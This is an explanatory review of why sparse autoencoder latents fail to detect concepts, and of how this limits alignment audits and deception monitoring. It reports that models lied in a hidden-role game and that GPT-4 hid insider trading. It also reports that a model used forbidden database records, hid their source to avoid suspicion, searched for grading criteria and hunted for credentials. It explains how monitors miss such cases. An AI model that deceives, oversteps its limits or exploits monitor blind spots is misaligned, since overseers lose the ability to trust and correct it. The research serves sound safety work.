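| Wrong token or layer | In the activations at another token or layer |
| Activation below the threshold | In the same latent, but too weak to count |
| True absence | Nowhere |

With absorption and splitting, other latents in the dictionary still hold the information. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with an invented set of ten words beginning with S. The general latent fires on seven of them, another latent fires on "short" and "small", and a third fires on "sound". The paper does not treat the three misses as pure false negatives, because other latents account for them, but someone who reads only the general latent still misses these words.

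A dictionary may also have no latent for a concept, especially a rare one. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million latents. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to have one that represents only a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction may still contain the information through a combination of broader latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

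*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports similar results for image models. Very few of its bird photographs showed purple underparts, and the dictionary learned no dedicated latent for them. None of the four images the method retrieved for this attribute showed it. For attributes in general, groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did in all four dictionary designs tested on the bird photographs.

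A label can also be too broad. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires strongly on a hostile remark about French people but is exactly zero on a question about how to build a bomb. The paper labels it a detector of unethical content based on stereotypes, which fits both results. If someone had labelled it "unethical content" after reading only its strongest examples, its silence on the bomb question would look like a false negative. The same dictionary has another latent for requests for harmful instructions.

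A detector can also miss a concept by reading the wrong token. In the couplet, the latents for the planned word were active only on the line break, so a detector that read any other token would have missed the plan. Reading the wrong layer can cause the same error, because a model can move information, such as a word's first letter, to another position in its later layers.

Finally, the latent may respond too weakly to pass the threshold. Partial absorption can cause this, and so can the sparsity penalty used in training. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* suggests, but does not test, that this penalty suppresses weak responses and shrinks the remaining ones, so the strongest activations stand out less from moderate ones.

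The latent's activation alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, though lowering the threshold may recover some weak responses. The later section on finding missed cases describes tests that use other information.

### How much one silence lowers the probability

A silent latent can still be good evidence that a text lacks the concept. How good depends on how common the concept is (the base rate), on the latent's recall, and on its specificity, used here in the medical sense of the share of concept-free texts on which the latent is silent. Bayes' rule gives

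P(concept | silent) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s]

where b is the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, and a latent detects it with recall 0.8 and specificity 0.99. The latent is silent on 20 of the 100 texts with the concept and on 891 of the 900 without it. Since 20 of these 911 texts contain the concept, the latent's silence lowers the probability that a text contains it from 10% to about 2.2%.

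Suppose the 20 misses all belong to one subtype, which a specific latent has absorbed. This subtype makes up 2% of all the texts (20 of 1,000) and 2.2% of the silent texts (20 of 911). The latent's silence therefore rules out the subtypes it can detect, but makes the absorbed subtype slightly more likely.

In another collection, all 100 texts with the concept might belong to the absorbed subtype. Recall is then 0, so the latent is silent on those 100 texts and on 891 others. The chance that a silent text contains the concept is 100/991, or about 10.1%, practically the same as before checking the latent. The 2.2% figure is correct for the original mix of texts, but it does not apply to a source where the concept appears mostly as the absorbed subtype.

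A low base rate can hide a latent's false negatives. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept and the latent has recall 0.8, silence lowers the chance that a text contains the concept to about one in 5,000. A monitor could then report that 99.98% of the texts it didn't flag are clean, but 99.9% of all the texts are clean.

### Why repeated silence may add nothing

Testing more inputs may not make up for a latent's imperfect recall, because its misses can be correlated. If a latent with recall 0.8 misses each input independently, the chance that it misses ten inputs in a row is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten inputs belong to one fully absorbed subtype, the latent is silent on all of them.

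We usually don't know whether the inputs belong to an absorbed subtype. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of producing only texts with the concept, and otherwise produces only texts without it. Suppose also that its texts with the concept all belong to one subtype, and that the latent never fires on absorbed subtypes, which make up 20% of cases, but always fires on the rest. The table shows the chance that the source's texts contain the concept after the latent stays silent on n of them, and what that chance would be if misses were independent.

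| Silent texts | Independent misses | One subtype per source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 2.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 80 million | 2.4% |

In the right-hand column, one silence rules out every subtype that the latent can detect, so further silences on texts of the same subtype give no more evidence that the concept is absent. They even slightly raise the chance that it is present, because the latent sometimes fires by mistake. It would fire at least once on ten concept-free texts about 10% of the time, so ten silences are slightly less likely from a harmless source.

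Real inputs often cluster in this way. Someone who wants forged documents may ask for them in ten different wordings, and a tester who fills in a template produces many texts of one kind. The chance that all the texts are absorbed then depends on how many subtypes they cover, not on how many texts there are. For three subtypes, drawn independently in proportion to how common they are, the chance is 0.2^3, or 0.8%.

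Any cause of misses that affects a whole kind of text, not just absorption, produces the same correlation. For example, the "living room" latent that fires only on the English phrase would not fire on any of ten French texts about living rooms. Average recall is misleading whenever the cases of interest resemble one another and differ from the average case.

### When silence is good evidence

If a latent fires on nearly every example of every subtype of a concept, its silence is strong evidence that the concept is absent, regardless of which subtype the texts come from. For example, with a recall of 0.98 on every subtype, one silence lowers a 10% chance that the concept is present to about 0.22%. Measuring recall separately for each subtype shows whether a latent meets this condition.

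The test requires many labelled examples. If a latent fires on all ten examples of a subtype, its true recall could still be 0.74, because a latent with that recall would fire on all ten about 5% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that recall is at least 0.95 takes about 60 examples without a miss, or 1,200 for 20 subtypes. The same examples could train a dense probe, which usually detects concepts better, so testing a latent this way removes much of the advantage of not needing labels.

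Choosing the right subtypes is also hard. Absorption depends on which latents the dictionary has learned, and these can be as narrow as a single word. The "starts with S" latent might have high recall on nouns, verbs and adjectives when each is tested separately, and still not fire on "short". Suppose the tested subtypes cover 95% of cases with a recall of 0.98, and the latent misses everything else. Average recall is then 0.93, and if the latent is silent once, a 10% chance that the concept is present falls to about 0.8%. But the chance stays at 10% for a source whose cases all come from the untested 5%.

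The sensitivity scores of Tian and colleagues are a partial substitute for this test. With a score of 0.93, about their average for dictionaries with 65,000 latents, the chance that the concept is present after one silence would also be roughly 0.8%. But their test can miss an absorbed subtype, so even a high score is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Even if a latent passes a thorough test on labelled texts, its silence is mainly evidence that the concept is absent from the text. A latent might fire on every text that describes a lie and still be silent when the model is about to deceive someone in innocent-looking words. Measuring recall for the model's own intentions requires cases in which those intentions are known, and texts that mention deception do not provide them.

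### When a dictionary suggests that a model lacks a concept

Some researchers have used dictionaries to find concepts that one model has and another lacks. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the decoder direction for the base model has zero length, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. Researchers had taken such "chat-only" latents to represent concepts that chat training introduced.

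Minder and colleagues tested this assumption on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder whose penalty for each latent was

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the latent's activation and the other terms are the lengths of its decoder directions. It had 3,176 chat-only latents. But this penalty can make a concept look absent from the base model in two ways.

If the concept is weaker in the base model, shrinking d_base to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept then remains in the base model's reconstruction error. Alternatively, the crosscoder can use a chat-only latent and a separate base-only latent to represent a concept that both models share. Their combined penalty, f‖d_chat‖ + f‖d_base‖, is the same as that of a single shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose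 directions were identical. Neither effect is absorption, because neither requires one concept to imply another.

One test of whether a concept is really missing from the base model takes each latent's contribution to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. This is divided by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the direction, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. The test calculates one ratio for the reconstruction and another for the reconstruction error, and counts a latent as chat-specific only if the first is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds.

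A crosscoder trained with batch TopK, which does not penalise decoder lengths, did much better, and most of its chat-only latents passed. The false absences therefore came largely from the training loss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later design for comparing models, also uses batch TopK for this reason.

Even if a latent passes, the base model may still have the concept. The ratios test for only one direction, and the base model could represent the concept along another. Minder and colleagues also say that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now appears in different contexts. They tested only the middle layers of small models.

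The latents also left out much of what makes the chat model different, so searching them would not reveal everything that chat training changed. Minder and colleagues combined parts of the two models' activations and measured how closely the resulting outputs matched the chat model's. Over full responses, adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the base model's reconstruction gave a slightly closer match than using the dictionary's latents. Over the first few tokens, the latents gave a much closer match.

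### Latents missing from a circuit

Circuit analysis tries to find the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to its output. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of the model from that part's input instead of reconstructing its own input. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, which shows the active latents and how strongly each one influences the others and the output. Graphs made with the software package *circuit-tracer* include latents with non-zero activations, input tokens and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. A silent latent cannot appear in the graph, so its absence there gives no evidence about the concept beyond the fact that the latent did not fire.

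Ablation experiments showed that the model's answer that "short" starts with S depended on the "starts with S" direction inside the latent for that word. But a graph built from the dictionary's latents would explain the answer with the "short" latent and omit the "starts with S" latent. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the word's first letter and made no use of a general representation of the letter. Chanin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

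Two graphs with no latents in common may still describe the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They therefore treat the amount of generalisation they find across prompts as a lower bound. They also found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and they leave open whether the transcoder lacked the latents in the other poems or the model had not planned any words.

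Other parts of the computation are missing from the graphs for different reasons. The original method did not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws information from. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in jumbled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

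Sometimes a latent is silent because the model has suppressed it, and that suppression helps produce the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and latents for familiar people suppress them. The model's answer to a question about Michael Jordan depends on these default latents being off, but a standard attribution graph omits them. Anthropic researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

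Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as evidence that certain mechanisms exist. They write that failing to find problems would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, if a method found a real problem a quarter of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of danger to 7.7%.

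## Auditing models for deception and harmful intent

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend, or hides what it is doing. Auditors examine the model's activations as well as its output, because a convincing lie looks like an honest answer. To test how well audits work, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. Their techniques included analysis of the training data, behavioural tests and sparse autoencoders.

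Outside such an exercise, nobody knows in advance what an audit should find. The consequences of a silent false negative depend on how the auditor uses the latents.

### Watching chosen latents and comparing transcripts

In one method, the auditor searches a dictionary's labels for worrying concepts such as "deception" or "manipulation", runs the dictionary on transcripts of the model's behaviour, and reads the transcripts on which the chosen latents fire. The auditor therefore does not read any deceptive transcript that these latents miss.

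Searching latents by label can also miss relevant ones. If a latent labelled "forged invoices" has absorbed the deception direction, a search for "deception" will not return it, just as a search for the letter S does not return the latent for "short".

The other method compares two sets of transcripts, such as those in which a model broke a rule and those in which it did not. The auditor ranks the latents by how much their activity differs between the sets and inspects the ones at the top. The auditor doesn't have to name the concept beforehand, but can still overlook it if its latent silently fails to fire.

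For example, suppose sets A and B each have 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive in A and 50 in B. The extra 50 in A all belong to subtypes on which the general latent is silent because specific latents have absorbed them. The general latent then fires on 50 transcripts in each set and shows no difference. If a single specific latent covers the extra cases, it fires on 50 transcripts in A and none in B, and the ranking will probably put it at the top. If ten specific latents share the extra cases equally, each fires on five transcripts in A and none in B.

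A difference of five to zero is easy to get by chance. A latent that fires on five transcripts at random has a 1 in 32 chance of firing only on set A. If 1,000 latents each fire on five transcripts, about 31 of them will show the same difference as the ten that matter. The comparison is therefore better than a label search when one specific latent fires on the missing cases, but not necessarily when many latents each fire on a few of them.

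### Lies in a game of hidden roles

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried the label search on lies that models told in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players have secret loyalties. They give the model an invented record of earlier rounds, and it joins in round six as the hidden fascist leader, who wins if the other players elect him president. Two players demand to know whether it is a fascist or a liberal. The researchers tell the model that the rules forbid lying in speeches but that nobody enforces this, and they instruct it to play ruthlessly to win.

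The set-up makes lies easy to recognise, because the model knows its role and either admits it or claims to be a liberal. All 38 models tested, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and GPT, lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 2 to 30 trials per model, which they consider too few for meaningful confidence intervals. They also acknowledge that they cannot conclude whether models lie spontaneously, because the models were instructed to win ruthlessly. This matters less for testing a detector, which mainly needs texts known to be lies.

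To find suitable latents, the team searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for labels containing words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The table shows how these latents behaved on the lies.

| Latent | Label | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent on most |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent on most |
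| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent on most |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent on most |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

These four latents were also mostly inactive on selected examples from an earlier study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. In that study, GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and then hid this from its managers.

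The claim in the paper's subtitle that "our current safety tools are blind" goes far beyond the evidence. The paper does not give the activation threshold. It also gives no count of the transcripts behind the latent results, so "most" cannot be converted into a recall figure. An appendix lists latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which may mean only that the keyword search found them, but could also mean that they fired. The abstract calls the findings "preliminary". The team had no computing budget and lost some of its game records when a website that hosted the models closed.

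### Why the deception latents may have been silent

The simplest explanation is that the labels suggest broader coverage than the latents have. A latent for misinformation in news contexts should not be expected to fire on a speech in a party game, so its inactivity there is not a false negative. The label "Falsehoods in political speech" seems closer because the player is addressing an imaginary parliament, but that latent may respond to texts that discuss politicians' lies, and the sentence "I am a Liberal" does not discuss lying.

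The latent for secrecy fits this explanation. The game's instructions are full of secret loyalties and hidden roles, so latent 5665 may have fired on the subject of the game without detecting the lie. Honest answers to the same prompt would help settle this, because the subject would be the same. The games produced some, including most of Grok 3's, but the paper does not compare the latents on honest and deceptive answers. It lists additional control conditions as future work.

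Alternatively, the latents may have fired on a token that nobody examined. At the end of the prompt, before it writes anything, a model might decide to lie, just as latents for a planned rhyme were active on a line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper does not report which tokens the team checked or how results differed across tokens.

A further problem with the insider-trading examples is that GPT-4 wrote the lies, while the latents were computed from Gemma's activations on the text. Those activations don't include GPT-4's internal representations while it was lying. At best, a Gemma latent could show that Gemma recognises a lie when it reads one, which is different from detecting a model's own deception.

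The paper contains none of the checks that established absorption for "short". The team did not train a dense probe on the transcripts to see whether the information was there, or examine what the other active latents contributed. The secrecy latent could be the absorbing one, but nobody has tested that.

Absorption also requires more assumptions than wrong labels do. Neither the "deception and betrayal" latent nor the "deception and manipulation" latent fired, so both would have to lose the same cases to more specific latents. That is possible, because one specific latent can carry several general directions, but overly broad labels would explain why neither fired without this coincidence. Wrong labels therefore seem the most likely cause, although no experiment in the paper separates them from the other two explanations.

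DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent the lies by changing latents directly. They used Llama 3.3 70B with a dictionary from Goodfire, and a version of the game in which snails and slugs replaced the political parties. They adjusted more than 100 latents, many with labels about deception, lying or concealment. Turning down latents with deception labels one at a time did not stop the model from claiming to be a snail, and neither did turning up the ones they tried, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent.

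Some of these latents may already have been inactive, so that turning them down changed nothing, but the paper does not report whether they were active beforehand. Wrong labels would also explain this result, as would a model that can produce the same lie in several ways. The comparison with bananas is useful because a topic shows up in the words of a text, whereas a lie need not.

### Comparing trades with refusals

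The same paper also compares two sets of transcripts. The team built 149 prompts from the insider-trading study and sorted a Llama 70B model's answers into three groups. In "engagement" answers the model made the illegal trade, and in "helpful" answers it found the trade without making it. All other answers, the largest group, counted as refusals. The team then ranked latents by the absolute difference between their average activations on engagement and refusal answers. They used two Goodfire dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, a labeled one for an 8B model and an unlabeled one for a 70B model.

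Plots of the activations showed separate clusters for engagement and refusal with both dictionaries. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as evidence that unlabelled latents, considered together, carry a signal that latents with deception labels miss. But the top latents in the labelled dictionary suggest a simpler explanation. They were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order contains quantities and trading code, and a refusal probably does not, so the latents could separate the two groups without representing deception.

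Making an illegal trade also differs from lying about it, which the trader in the original study did later, when it reported to its managers. The game and the trading prompts therefore differ in both method and the concept the latents had to detect, so comparing them does not show that labels were the problem. With about 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents will also separate the groups by chance, and the paper reports no test on held-out prompts.

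### Probes that read every latent

Probes on dense activations are the main alternative to label searches. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published linear probes for strategic deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes one of the Apollo team's methods, in which they append the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's response, fill in the answer "No", and apply the probe there. The paper reports that this method separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly. Because the probe always reads the same place after the response, researchers also don't have to guess where in the response the model represents its lie.

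Moustafa and colleagues tested how well such probes transfer to other kinds of lie, and whether latents make better inputs than dense activations. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For the comparison, they used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and let the probes use all 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary.

The test lies came from four sets in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. In the first, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it denies knowing the user's gender, which its fine-tuning had taught it to keep secret. In the third, it picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about biology or cybersecurity after a harmful request. In the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous. The table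 shows the results for logistic regression, with recall at a probability threshold of 0.5.

| Lie | AUROC, dense | AUROC, latents | Recall, dense | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denies hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

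The latents did about as well as the dense activations, but mostly because both did badly. On three of the four sets, the probes performed at or barely above chance. On the last set, the AUROC was 0.35, which means the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. With Mistral Small 3.1, another open model, the AUROC for dense activations was as low as 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the direction the probe learned from ordinary lies is reversed when a model denies dangerous knowledge.

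The follow-up question did not help the probes either. The follow-up probe trained on DolusChat had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58 on Gemma's dense activations. When the team trained a new probe on the follow-up activations from half of each test set and tested it on the other half, the AUROCs rose to between 0.61 and 0.92. The results for latents were almost the same, with AUROCs in the same range. The activations therefore contained at least some of the information needed to detect the lies, and the dictionary preserved it. The original probes failed because the lies in DolusChat were too different from those in the test sets.

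The team did not test single latents, so these results do not show how well they would do. A probe on all the latents can use the specific ones that fire in place of a general one, so it could match a dense probe even if every single latent had very poor recall. The lower recall with latents in all four rows might suggest that subtypes absent from the training data have their own latents, to which the probe gave no useful weight. The evidence for this is thin, because a probe that also used products of pairs of inputs had higher recall with latents than with dense activations on the last set (0.36 against 0.20), and the team did not test any of the differences for statistical significance.

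The poor transfer of the dense probes matters more for anyone who relies on a latent labelled "deception". Either the lies share no single direction in the activations or the training examples did not isolate it, since a dense probe should otherwise have found the lies in all four sets. Dense probes for harmful intent, by contrast, transferred almost perfectly to new jailbreaks in the Google DeepMind study.

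The team also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best type of training data changed with the test set and the layer. The mixture of all three was never the best, which would be surprising if each type added examples of the same concept. If deception is a family of loosely related concepts in these models, there may be no general latent for it. Misses by a latent labelled "deception" would then not be absorption, because there would be no shared parent direction for specific latents to absorb.

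### Using dictionaries for discovery instead

*Position*, which Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that much of the disappointment with dictionaries comes from using them for the wrong task. It claims that dictionaries do poorly at detection, which means finding the texts that contain a known concept such as deception, but are powerful for discovery, which means finding the concepts that matter in a set of texts.

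As negative evidence, the paper cites the study of 113 classification tasks and a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who wrote synthetic texts for 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected these concepts better than latents did. As positive evidence, it cites Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhymes and arithmetic, and a study by Movva and colleagues of which concepts predict how many readers engage with a news headline. Movva and colleagues trained a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and turned the latents' labels into hypotheses. People rated these hypotheses as more helpful than those from other methods.

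*Position* explains why a silent miss does less damage when latents are used to suggest concepts. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label every headline for that concept directly and discard the activations. If the latent for protests failed to fire on some headlines about protests, the labelling catches them, and the researchers can then check whether the concept predicts engagement. A monitor for deception has no such later step, because the latent's output is the final result.

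The argument covers only concepts that a latent has suggested, and absorption can keep a concept from being suggested. Suppose headlines about riots attract readers, other headlines about protests do not, and a latent for riots has absorbed the protest direction. The general protest latent then does not fire on the riot headlines and does not predict engagement. If the riot latent predicts engagement, the researchers discover a true but narrower fact. If the effect is spread over many specific latents, each may be too rare to stand out, as in the example of the two sets of transcripts, and the researchers may discover nothing.

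This loss is tolerable in a study of headlines, where the finding is only that some concept matters, not that the list of concepts is complete. An auditor often does need to claim that the list is complete. One question *Position* proposes for dictionaries is which undesirable behaviours language models exhibit. An auditor can directly check any behaviour the search finds, but a behaviour it does not find could be absent or could have been missed. Discovery therefore avoids the problem of silent latents only for the behaviours it finds.

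The paper argues that many important questions in several fields do not involve known concepts, in response to the objection that the most important problems do. It also leaves open that dictionaries may become useful for known concepts. It attributes the poor detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activations. The results for Gemma 2 27B suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since probes on all the latents did nearly as well as dense probes on that model.

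### What Anthropic infers from activity and silence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes an audit that combines the two methods. The team started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They chose latents by comparing activations on pairs of examples with and without each concept. This avoids relying on the labels, but the chosen latents can only be as varied as the examples.

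The team regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a latent had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

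These steps deal carefully with false alarms, but they cannot catch misses, because a transcript below the threshold does not enter any group. Since the threshold is high, the pipeline would probably also miss cases of partial absorption, where the latent fires only weakly. The system card does not estimate how many concerning transcripts the pipeline missed. It presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful, which requires only that some of the alarms are correct.

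When latents fire, Anthropic usually interprets them as signs of what the model represents about its own actions. In one episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it found. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong. The workaround was a valid solution, and the tool was missing because of an accident in the training set-up, so the output alone would have given little reason for concern.

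A latent's activity does not directly show what the model intends. The team tested a latent for unsafe and risky code on a transcript in which the model searched the computer's memory for login credentials. Turning the latent down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, while turning it up moderately made the model more likely to stop and refuse. The latent seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is bad, so strong activity could precede either misconduct or a refusal.

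The system card also treats the absence of active latents as evidence about the model's intent. In one task, an early version of the model had instructions to stay out of some database records, which held the correct answer. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer, then submitted that answer without disclosing its source and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Because no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, Anthropic infers that the broad search was "genuinely accidental".

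This silence is better evidence than most because latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly once the answer had appeared, so the dictionary had working latents for this kind of misconduct in this transcript. But those latents fired on an answer already in the model's context. A deliberate plan to make the search too broad would be a different state, and the system card does not report how often the latents detect such plans.

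When the model later reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, latents for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. This reading and the earlier one can both be right if the search was an accident but the use of the answer was deliberate. Still, the interpretation depends heavily on which latents happen to fire, since the earlier reading rests entirely on latents being inactive and the later one on latents being active.

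In the credentials case, latents for security risks fired, but neither the latents nor a second method gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. Anthropic was more cautious here, reporting a lack of evidence without concluding that the model thought it was behaving properly.

The second method was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. It can reveal concepts for which nobody has chosen a latent, but it sometimes invents details. Anthropic also used it to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. In simulated audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no signs of this awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some form of it. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns showed it. But a separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer,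 so one method may find signs of awareness in a turn where the other finds none.

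## Finding and recovering the missed cases

An auditor can find texts where a latent may have missed its concept by running the latent and a dense linear probe on the same texts and collecting those that only the probe flags. Some of these will be the probe's own errors, so someone has to read them. With a few measurements on each confirmed miss, the auditor can then distinguish causes that look identical in the latent's output, which matters because the cause determines which repairs can work.

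### Diagnosing one missed input

The case study of "short" by Chanin and colleagues includes most of the steps needed for a general diagnosis, which also requires a few more for causes that did not arise there.

The auditor first checks that the latent fires on ordinary examples of the concept and that its decoder direction aligns clearly with the probe's, as latent 6510's does for "starts with S". If the latent also fails on ordinary examples, its label is probably wrong, and there is little point in looking for what replaced it on one input.

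Next, the auditor applies the probe at the token and layer that the latent reads. If the probe detects the concept only at another token or layer, the latent was reading the wrong place. If the probe doesn't detect the concept anywhere, the model may not represent the concept on this text, or may represent it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The probe may also have had no similar examples in training, which is a likely reason the probes trained on DolusChat failed on other kinds of lie.

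If the probe finds the concept, the auditor checks the general latent's exact activation. A value above zero but below the threshold means a lower threshold would catch this input. The concept may be weak in this text, but if the probe's score is high, partial absorption is more likely.

Then the auditor works out which latents supply the concept's direction. Let p be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let e be the reconstruction error, a − â. The activation's component along p splits exactly into

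a·p = Σ f_i (d_i·p) + b_dec·p + e·p

where f_i is a latent's activation and d_i its decoder direction. The term with b_dec is the same for every input, so only the others can distinguish one text from another. Suppose they add up to 10 on a missed input. If the general latent supplies 0 and a single specific latent supplies 9, absorption is the leading explanation. If the general latent supplies 2 and the specific latent 7, the absorption is partial. If 15 latents supply 0.6 each, either several latents share the absorbed direction or the dictionary has no latent for this part of the concept. If the error term supplies 8, the dictionary has failed to reconstruct the concept, and no choice of latents can bring it back.

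Splitting can also cause a large contribution from one other latent. Reading the texts that activate that latent usually makes this clear, as it did for the letter L.

Finally, the auditor sets the specific latent to zero and measures how the model's behaviour changes, then repeats the test with the probe direction removed from the latent's decoder. If the effect disappears in the second test, the model was using the absorbed direction. If the effect remains, the latent affects the behaviour for some other reason, such as the identity of the word. If the first test shows no effect, the latent may still contain the direction, but the model either does not use it at that token or has already copied the information to a later one.

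This last step is the hardest to apply to other concepts. It suits first letters because the model can answer with a single token. For harmful requests, one could ask the model whether a request is harmful and compare its scores for "yes" and "no". That would show only whether the model uses the direction to answer the question, not whether it uses the direction to decide how to respond to the request.

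| Probe | General latent | What supplies the probe direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the concept only at another token or layer | Silent | Not applicable | Wrong token or layer |
| Finds it nowhere | Silent | Not applicable | No linear representation, or a poor probe |
| Finds it | Silent on ordinary cases too | Other latents | Wrong label |
| Finds it, but weakly | Below threshold | Mostly the general latent | Threshold too high |
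| Finds it | Weak | Mostly a specific latent | Partial absorption |
| Finds it | Silent | A latent for a narrower concept | Absorption |
| Finds it | Silent | A latent that is visibly about the same concept | Splitting |
| Finds it | Silent | Many latents, a little each | Shared absorption, or no latent for the concept |
| Finds it | Silent | The reconstruction error | Incomplete reconstruction |

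Several causes can contribute to the same miss. For example, a dictionary might reconstruct only half of the direction, and a specific latent might supply that half.

### The projection test in SAEBench

Ablations are slow, and for first letters they stop working in the later layers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced them in SAEBench's absorption test with projections onto the probe direction, as in the formula above. Chanin and colleagues had outlined a similar change but preferred ablations for their own paper, whose main aim was to show that absorption exists.

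The test takes every token whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. For each one, it adds up what the letter's general latents contribute along p (S_main) and what all the other latents with a positive contribution add (S_abs). If S_main already reaches the activation's own component along p, the token's absorption score is zero. Otherwise it is

score = S_abs / (S_abs + S_main)

If the general latent contributes 2 and three other latents contribute 5, 2 and 1, the score is 8/10. The absorption rate described earlier does not count this token, because the general latent fires.

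Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure because they had inspected dictionaries by hand and found cases that the older one missed. Often the general latent still fired weakly, or several latents together compensated for it. In some dictionaries, most cases of absorption had one or both of these features, so the older measure would miss most of the absorption. Some of the affected inputs are easy to recover, because the general latent still fires weakly on them.

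For the same reason, the score is not the share of cases that a latent misses. A latent that fires at a fifth of its proper strength on every token would score about 0.8. Its recall would be 100% with a threshold of zero and 0% with a threshold at half its proper strength.

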